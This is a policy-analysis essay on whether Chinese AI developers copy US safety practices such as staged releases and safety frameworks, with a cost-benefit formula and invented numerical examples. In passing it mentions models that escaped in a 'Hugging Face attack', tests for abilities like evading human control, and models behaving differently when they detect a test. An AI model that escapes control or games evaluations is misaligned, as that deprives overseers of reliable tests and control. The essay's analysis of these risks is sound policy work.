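Glasswing may even have increased the desire for a Chinese equivalent. Anthropic first gave access to selected American organisations, according to Shen, so Chinese defenders did not get the same head start. A Chinese company could reasonably respond by building a powerful hacking model and handling it carefully, and Zhipu did both.

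### One word for safety and security

Some critics doubt that Chinese and American developers mean the same thing by safety. Their doubts centre on the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. Paul Triolo, writing for Asia Society, observes that in Chinese discussions of AI the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to weapons or loss of control. People close to the regulators told another Asia Society contributor that in practice it means security and control of information.

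Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, applies this to the December 2024 commitments. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the national standard for generative AI, whose list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Colville also looked at sample test questions that a body involved in drafting the standard helped write. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

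Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models named no programmes and only praised the government's work. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, but also promoted government initiatives. On this reading, a company that promises to "red-team" its model is mainly promising to check the politics of the model's answers, and its pledge shares only vocabulary with the Seoul commitments.

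The Communist Party's interest in control supports this view, because rules that serve it would exist whatever American companies did. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, notes in DigiChina's collection that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy. The term can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Jamestown Foundation argues that Chinese AI governance is part of a wider effort to strengthen the party's power at home and shape norms abroad.

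### Home-grown safety research

China has its own history of concern about dangerous AI. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led work in 2019 on principles that included safe and controllable AI, four years before Anthropic published its first framework. Singer and colleagues also describe a rise in Chinese technical safety research by 2023. Chinese scientists published surveys of methods for keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, and built SALAD-Bench, which tests for risks including weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation.

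According to Asia Society, institutions in Shanghai and Beijing had developed different strengths by 2026. The Shanghai AI Lab built testing tools such as OpenCompass, which runs hundreds of benchmarks. Researchers in Beijing, including Zeng Yi's group, worked on which frontier risks to test for and how to include them in policy.

Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at China's Tsinghua University, also describes parallel development. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao describes leaders of AI companies in both countries speaking more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence, while both governments gave safety more attention. Xiao doesn't present either country as learning from the other.

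These arguments explain Chinese content rules well, but not the specific borrowings. A domestic tradition of *anquan* doesn't explain why the pledge ends with the same item as the American list, or why TC260 used the same four verbs about weapons as President Biden's order. The Shanghai AI Lab acknowledged that it was extending foreign frameworks. Chinese research also developed in contact with foreign research. In May 2023, for example, Chinese academics signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, on the risk of extinction from AI.

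Colville's argument is also weaker for the 2026 releases, because Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent all acted on hacking, which is not among the standard's 31 risks. *Anquan* means both safety and security, which may help to explain why Chinese developers started with hacking. A model that breaks into computers is a conventional security problem, so a company can take it seriously without accepting foreign ideas about machines escaping control.

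Those ideas are becoming more prominent too. Arcesati says Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech contains his first known mention of loss of control (失控) specific to AI, though she doubts that it reflects the same concerns foreign safety researchers have. People involved in TC260's 2025 framework told Sheehan that such risks were on the agenda, but that they hadn't made up their minds about them. Undecided officials may be open to American ideas, but also to those of their own scientists.

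The domestic history therefore doesn't rule out imitation, but it limits how much difference imitation can have made. If Chinese institutions could have developed similar tests themselves, the American example may only have led them to adopt a practice a year or two earlier.

### Why statistics can't settle the question

The causal effect of the US example on a Chinese developer can be expressed as the probability that the developer adopts a practice if the United States adopts it, minus the probability if the United States does not. There is evidence only for the first probability. After American companies had set the precedents, five of the nine leading Chinese developers (56%) took visible precautions. Without the precedents, the number could have been anything from none to all nine. The data alone are therefore consistent with an average effect anywhere from plus 56 to minus 44 percentage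 points.

The effect could be negative because American experience can also encourage risk-taking. For example, a developer might conclude from past releases that open weights are harmless. Narrowing the range requires assumptions about what Chinese companies would have done otherwise, and a more elaborate calculation can't replace those assumptions.

Shipan and Volden could compare hundreds of American cities that passed antismoking laws at different times. But the nine Chinese developers aren't independent cases, because they share a government and a labour market and watch one another's releases. All of them could read about Mythos in April 2026, so there is no group of similar companies that hadn't heard of it. Nobody can observe what Zhipu would have done if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone.

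Comparing which dangers the companies addressed helps a little to distinguish imitation from a common response. American frameworks cover biological weapons as well as hacking, so a simple imitator should have taken up both, whereas a company reacting to its own model should have started with whichever ability was growing fastest. Tencent addressed biology as well as hacking, but Zhipu and Moonshot concentrated on hacking, which favours a common response. However, the most prominent American precedent was also about hacking, so imitation could explain their focus too.

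### Documents and interviews that would help

Internal records could do more to settle this question than additional releases would. For GLM-5.3, the most useful records would show when Zhipu decided on the delay and what test results its managers had by then. A decision made before the jump in hacking ability would suggest imitation or official pressure, while one made just after it would suggest a response to the danger. Planning notes might also show whether staff discussed Glasswing and which alternatives they rejected.

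Earlier drafts of the December 2024 commitments would show whether they ever contained thresholds and, if so, who removed them. Notes from the commerce ministry's meetings would show whether officials asked for safety reviews or discussed only exports.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps. For their history of CnAISDA, Singer and colleagues used interviews along with hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents, and researchers could study a model release in the same way. They should interview engineers, lawyers and the people who deal with investors separately, because each group may remember a different reason. They should also establish the order of events before asking about motives, since people at a company have a reason to remember its caution as their own idea. The most revealing question for Zhipu's managers would be what they would have done with GLM-5.3 if Anthropic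 had released Mythos without restrictions.

Future releases could also provide clearer tests. If a Chinese company held back a model because of a danger that no American developer had acted on, imitation could not explain the decision. A company with a much weaker model might instead adopt Zhipu's procedure, which it would have to be doing for some reason other than the danger.

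## How much should possible imitation count in judging a US safety measure?

US lawmakers and companies must choose safety measures without knowing how much Chinese developers will imitate them. They can count possible imitation as a benefit, but only imitation that the US measure would cause.

### A formula for the value of a measure

The value of a US measure is:

**value = benefit at home + (causal increment × quality of the copy × benefit if China adopts) − cost**

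The terms mean the following:

- Value: how much better off the United States is with the measure than without it. Someone who cares equally about every country can use worldwide benefits and costs instead.
- Benefit at home: the harm Americans avoid because American developers follow the measure.
- Causal increment: how far US adoption raises the probability that a Chinese developer adopts the practice. If that probability rises from 30% to 50%, the increment is 0.2. For several developers it is an average, in which the most capable ones should count most.
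- Quality of the copy: a number from 0, for a copy that changes nothing, to 1, for a copy that works as well as the original.
- Benefit if China adopts: the harm Americans avoid if Chinese developers adopt the practice in full. This can be large, because a criminal anywhere can use a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital.
- Cost: everything the United States gives up, including staff time, lost sales and ground lost to rivals.

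Setting the value to zero and solving for the increment gives the break-even point, which is the smallest increment at which the measure is worth its cost:

**break-even increment = (cost − benefit at home) ÷ (quality of the copy × benefit if China adopts)**

If a measure's benefit at home covers its cost, the break-even increment is zero or negative. The United States should then adopt the measure even if no Chinese company follows, though China's receptiveness still affects the size of the gain. If the cost exceeds the benefit at home, the case for the measure depends on Chinese imitation. If the break-even increment is above 1, no amount of imitation can justify the measure, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 percentage points.

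### Three examples with invented numbers

All the numbers in these examples are invented and are in arbitrary points. The examples show the formula's results for a cheap measure, a moderately expensive one and a very expensive one.

| Measure | Benefit at home | Cost | Quality of the copy | Benefit if China adopts | Break-even increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 8 | −1 |
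| Delaying a release for testing | 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Slowing development | 20 | 80 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.75 |

For the delay, the cost exceeds the benefit at home by 2 points, and a Chinese copy would be worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. The break-even increment is therefore 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. The value of each measure changes with the increment as follows:

| Causal increment | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
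|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Delaying a release for testing | −2 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Slowing development | −60 | −52 | −36 | −12 | 12 |

Publishing a framework is worthwhile in every column. Slowing development is worthwhile only if the American example turns a probable Chinese refusal into near-certain agreement. An ordinary disagreement about Chinese receptiveness, say 10 versus 30 percentage points, changes the decision only for the delay.

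Someone unsure of the increment can use the average of the possibilities, because the value rises in proportion to the increment. If increments of 0 and 0.4 are equally likely, the average is 0.2 and the delay breaks even.

The Chinese releases of late 2026 are consistent with an average effect anywhere from minus 44 to plus 56 percentage points. If that range applied to all three measures, the framework would be worthwhile and slowing development would not, wherever in the range the effect fell. More research on Chinese imitation would therefore help most in judging measures like the delay, whose drawbacks slightly outweigh their benefits in the US.

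Climate researchers have measured an increase of this kind. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff report in *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies* that when a country puts a price on carbon emissions, the probability that a neighbouring country will do the same rises by several percentage points on average. Their simulations suggest that many countries could cut emissions more through this influence than at home.

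Such a small increment can add up to a large effect because one country may influence many others. When a country emits little, the cuts it prompts abroad can also easily exceed its cuts at home. According to *Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow*, a summary of the study, leadership matters most for countries with relatively small emissions.

The United States is in the opposite position on AI. It has the largest frontier industry, and only China's is comparable in strength. An increase of 5 percentage points would add only half a point to the value of the delay, when 2 points are needed.

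### What China would have done anyway

The formula should use how much a US practice raises the chance that China adopts it, not the total chance that China adopts it. Suppose Chinese developers have a 60% chance of delaying their releases if American developers do, and a 50% chance if they don't. The increase is 0.1, so the delay has a value of −1. Someone who put 0.6 into the formula would get +4 and recommend a measure that does more harm than good.

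The error grows as Chinese adoption becomes more likely for domestic reasons. Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, predicts that Chinese regulators will eventually restrict very capable open-weight models, because people will use them for hacking that embarrasses the Communist Party. If the chance of this is 80% without an American example, the example can raise it by at most 20 percentage points.

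Uren also wants the US government to talk to Chinese regulators now, to encourage such rules and influence their content. If he is right that the rules are coming, the talks would mainly improve them and make them arrive sooner. Similarly, if an American example makes a Chinese rule arrive one year sooner, it deserves credit only for that extra year.

### Late copies and empty copies

The quality of the copy can matter as much as the increment. If Chinese developers copied only the announcement of a delay, quality might be 0.05 instead of 0.5. The break-even increment would then be 2, above the maximum possible value of 1, so even certain imitation would not justify the delay. Zhipu's two-week wait was a better copy than an announcement alone, but much weaker than Glasswing.

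Lateness also reduces quality. Suppose a precaution is useful for 12 months, after which models with the same ability are available everywhere, and Chinese developers copy it four months late. Their copy then provides only eight months of protection, so quality falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, and the break-even increment for the delay rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

But copying a precaution late reduces its value only if Chinese models gain the dangerous ability before the precaution is in place. Kimi K3 was about six months behind the American frontier, according to an evaluation that Uren cites. With a gap of that size, a Chinese developer could copy a precaution four months late and still have it in place before building a model that needs it. Zhipu's delay came four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, but it applied to Zhipu's first model with comparable hacking ability.

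### When an American label backfires

The increment can also be negative, if American sponsorship makes a practice less acceptable in China. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong Ting of Tsinghua University (2026), gives the clearest Chinese argument for why this might happen. Dong describes Anthropic's staged release of Mythos as partly a claim to "the moral high ground". American institutions wrote most of the standards for judging such models, and Dong argues that access to Mythos followed geopolitical camps more than safety records. Dong thinks terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" now also serve as tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable.

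If a label of this kind reduced the chance of a Chinese delay from 50% to 40%, the increment would be −0.1 and the value of the American delay would fall from −2 to −3. The safety framework would still be worth 1.8, so a measure that is worthwhile at home can remain worthwhile overall even if it makes Chinese developers considerably less likely to adopt it.

Dong's article is one academic's argument and doesn't show that any developer has rejected a practice because it is American. Tsinghua published it on 13 August 2026, and Zhipu announced its own staged release the next day. Dong accepts that frontier models pose real biological, chemical and cyber risks, and wants rigorous tests of their most dangerous abilities before release. Dong's objection is to American institutions deciding alone what counts as safe.

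Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV made a related demand in a post quoted in Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). CCTV said the United States should first prove that its rules bind its own companies, for example by making them submit to third-party audits. If Chinese officials mean this, binding American developers first removes one objection to a similar Chinese rule. The think tank believes the United States has mostly met the demand, and points to state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires independent audits from January 2028. That assessment is generous, because the audits are more than a year away.

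### When the cost depends on China

The downside of publishing a framework is about the same whatever Chinese companies do, but the downside of slowing development is much greater if they carry on at full speed. The American lead is also small. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

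In the example, suppose slowing loses 20 points whatever China does, and another 100 if China does not slow as well. With a 40% chance that China slows, the expected loss is 20 + (0.6 × 100) = 80, the figure in the table. With a 10% chance it is 110, and with a 90% chance it is 30.

For this part of the cost, the total probability that China slows is the right number to use, whatever the reason for it. The United States avoids falling behind just as well if China slows because of its own accidents. So the same forecast of Chinese behaviour belongs in the cost, while only the increment belongs in the benefit. (This leaves out the lead the United States could gain by racing ahead while China slowed.)

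The climate research is a little reassuring, since other countries did not mainly respond to leadership by free-riding, or relying on the leader's efforts and making none of their own. But the comparison is weak for a slowdown in AI, because a country doesn't gain a military advantage by ignoring its neighbour's carbon price.

### When the United States retreats

If Chinese developers copy American precautions, they may also copy decisions to drop them. Suppose American developers already delay releases for testing and want to stop. They would avoid 12 points of drawbacks and lose 10 points of benefit at home, a net gain of 2. If stopping also made a Chinese delay 30 percentage points less likely, Americans would lose another 3 points, for a net loss of 1.

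Possible imitation may deserve less weight in judging a decision to drop a US safety measure than in judging a decision to adopt one. Once a practice is part of a Chinese standard, officials have their own reasons to keep it. TC260, for example, kept its warning about non-experts and weapons after Trump revoked the order that the warning probably came from. But a Chinese company that voluntarily delays releases because the leading American companies do could stop as soon as they stop.

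### "The Chinese won't pause"

The best-known argument against American restraint depends on the chance of Chinese developers adopting a precaution being close to zero, even if American developers adopt it first. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is right, the United States would fall behind and get no Chinese precautions in return.

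Bessent is probably right about a pause by the United States alone. Beijing publicly rejected American calls for "pacing". In July, after more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to help pace the industry, Hajdari also saw no sign that China wanted to slow down.

But Bessent's argument is incomplete even when applied to a pause, because it leaves out the benefit to Americans. If an American system that escaped human control were the greatest danger to them, a pause could be worthwhile whatever China did. The Center for American Progress also observes that Bessent's remark presupposes a China unwilling to cooperate, so a deal in which China slowed down too could change the calculation, though perhaps not US policy.

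Bessent doesn't apply the argument to every safety measure. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, quote him a week later as open to talks on "avoiding shared risks" that would cover both open and closed models. In November he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These positions are consistent with his argument if testing, unlike a pause, is worthwhile for each country regardless of what the other does. Trump was more sceptical and said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

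### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces risk because its own national security requires it, "regardless of what the other does". Such measures are justified even if they don't make Chinese developers any more likely to adopt similar ones. Of the three example measures, only the framework is justified on this basis.

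Sheehan still expects each country to influence the other. He writes that Chinese policy experts readily learn from American ideas and adapt them, and he wants the two countries to share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. This assumes that sharing technical methods would lead Chinese developers to do some safety work they otherwise wouldn't. It should also give better tests to developers that already want to test their models.

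Sharing safety methods carries a risk, because a method for detecting an ability can also help someone build it. Sheehan suggests that Americans should want even adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable". Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so the people who decide what to share would often have to guess the ratio. Where the risk seems too great, Sheehan would limit talks to broader approaches.

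He opposes trading chips for safety promises. Making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort, and he thinks a government that treats safety as a half-hearted concession won't make that effort. In terms of the formula, a bargain might raise the increment but would produce low-quality copies.

Sheehan also sees a benefit that the formula leaves out. When leaders know nothing about the other country's safety work, they tend to assume that it is racing recklessly, and they race harder themselves. Even if the other side's promises prove nothing, leaders can learn from talks whether it understands a risk.

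Sheehan's approach is the easiest of the four to defend, but it can't be used to judge a measure whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits in the US. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that parallel action may not be enough.

The Center for American Progress applies similar reasoning to research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and on keeping AI systems under control. It argues that publishing this research could benefit the United States even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers might use it to improve open-weight models that Americans then download. The argument requires publication to cause some improvement that would not have happened otherwise, but a small one is probably enough, since publishing a finished paper takes little effort.

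### An agreement instead of an example

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, wants an international agreement to stop the race towards superintelligence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) presents a collection of statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for a global framework based on consensus.

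MIRI's case requires a high chance that China would accept a joint slowdown, rather than that it would imitate a US one. The chances of acceptance and imitation can differ greatly, because a country that would exploit its rival's pause might still agree to a pause that binds both.

An agreement also reduces what the United States loses by slowing down. In the slowdown example, if both countries slowed and China would not otherwise have done so, the United States would gain 20 points from its own slowdown and 80 from China's, with only the basic loss of 20. The net value would be +80, compared with −60 for slowing alone without any effect on China. If China refused to sign, the United States would have lost little more than its diplomats' time.

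But the evidence for Chinese willingness is thin. Almost everything in MIRI's memo is a speech, a declaration or a scientist's warning, and none of it concerns how a Chinese developer behaved. A government can sincerely want global rules while rejecting particular limits another country proposes. The most specific commitment in the memo is Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which didn't require any company to slow down. The statements are a good reason to make China an offer, but not to act as if it had accepted.

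### Verification before reliance

An agreement is much less attractive if China might secretly break it. In the same example, if China cheated, the United States would lose the full 100 points for falling behind and gain nothing from China. Signing would be worthwhile only if the chance of China keeping the agreement were above 56%. If inspectors caught cheating early enough to limit the loss to 20 points, a 20% chance would be enough.

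This is the main argument for verification, which means checking a country's promise without having to trust that country. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by Chinese, American and British researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that outsiders can check. It distinguishes verification through oversight, proof and infrastructure, and cautions that some methods are more mature than others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), to which MIRI also contributed, is fairly optimistic that many agreements could be verified without speculative new technology, though some would first need major investment.

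According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (Amodo, 2026), a data centre might have to show, for example, that it is only running finished models, not training new ones, or that the model it runs is the one that passed certain tests. Amodo is building a pilot system that monitors network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the computation. Because it makes such hardware, it has a commercial interest in optimism about verification. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

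Dong supports verification from the Chinese side and acknowledges that a pledge without outside checks does little to reassure Washington. Dong also notes that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, which would partly address the Chinese fear that inspections would help foreign spies.

People who want verification first won't count on the quality of a copy until someone can check it, whether or not they think the increment is low. That is sensible for a slowdown, but a mistake for a safety framework or any other measure that is worthwhile in the US even if China never copies it, because waiting would only delay the benefit. Verification also can't measure the increment, because an inspector can see what a company does but not what it would have done without the US example.

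### What makes a measure easier to copy

American lawmakers and companies can design a safety measure so that it is more likely to be imitated, and imitated well. The simplest way is to publish the method. Washington's licensing regime for frontier models is poorly suited to imitation because in September 2026 the administration still kept its rules secret, which left Chinese developers no text to copy. The rules also exempted Chinese open-weight models, so those developers had no experience of complying with them.

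Publishing evidence also helps. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner, head of the Georgetown research centre CSET, as saying that "a huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what Americans observe and what they do about it. The think tank also suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and letting Chinese officials ask questions. Officials who understand how the models escaped have a reason to act even if they don't admire the United States.

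Practices that take few resources are easier to adopt, particularly for companies short of computing power, so a test that runs on a few chips is more likely to spread than one that needs thousands of long trials. Such practices are also more likely to be worthwhile for the United States even if they don't spread, so the case for them depends less on Chinese imitation. But the least demanding practices, such as publishing a safety framework without any tests, may achieve almost nothing.

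An international label, such as the Seoul text's, reduces the risk of backfire. Chinese leaders have repeatedly asked for AI rules under the United Nations. In July 2026 China launched its own body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Neither the United States nor the European Union is among them, so a practice with that organization's label might spread easily in China but be distrusted in Washington. The joint paper by Shih and colleagues is a more neutral model, because researchers from both countries can present its ideas at home as partly their own.

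Finally, a practice spreads better if others can run the tests. Dong argues that replicable third-party tests turn safety spending from a compliance cost of doubtful value into an investment with results a company can show. A Chinese developer could show the results to a foreign customer, and an American evaluator could repeat the tests on the downloaded weights without the developer's permission. For biological weapons, evaluators would have to share the procedure while keeping the dangerous questions private. They would also have to keep changing the tests, because models may behave differently when they detect a test.
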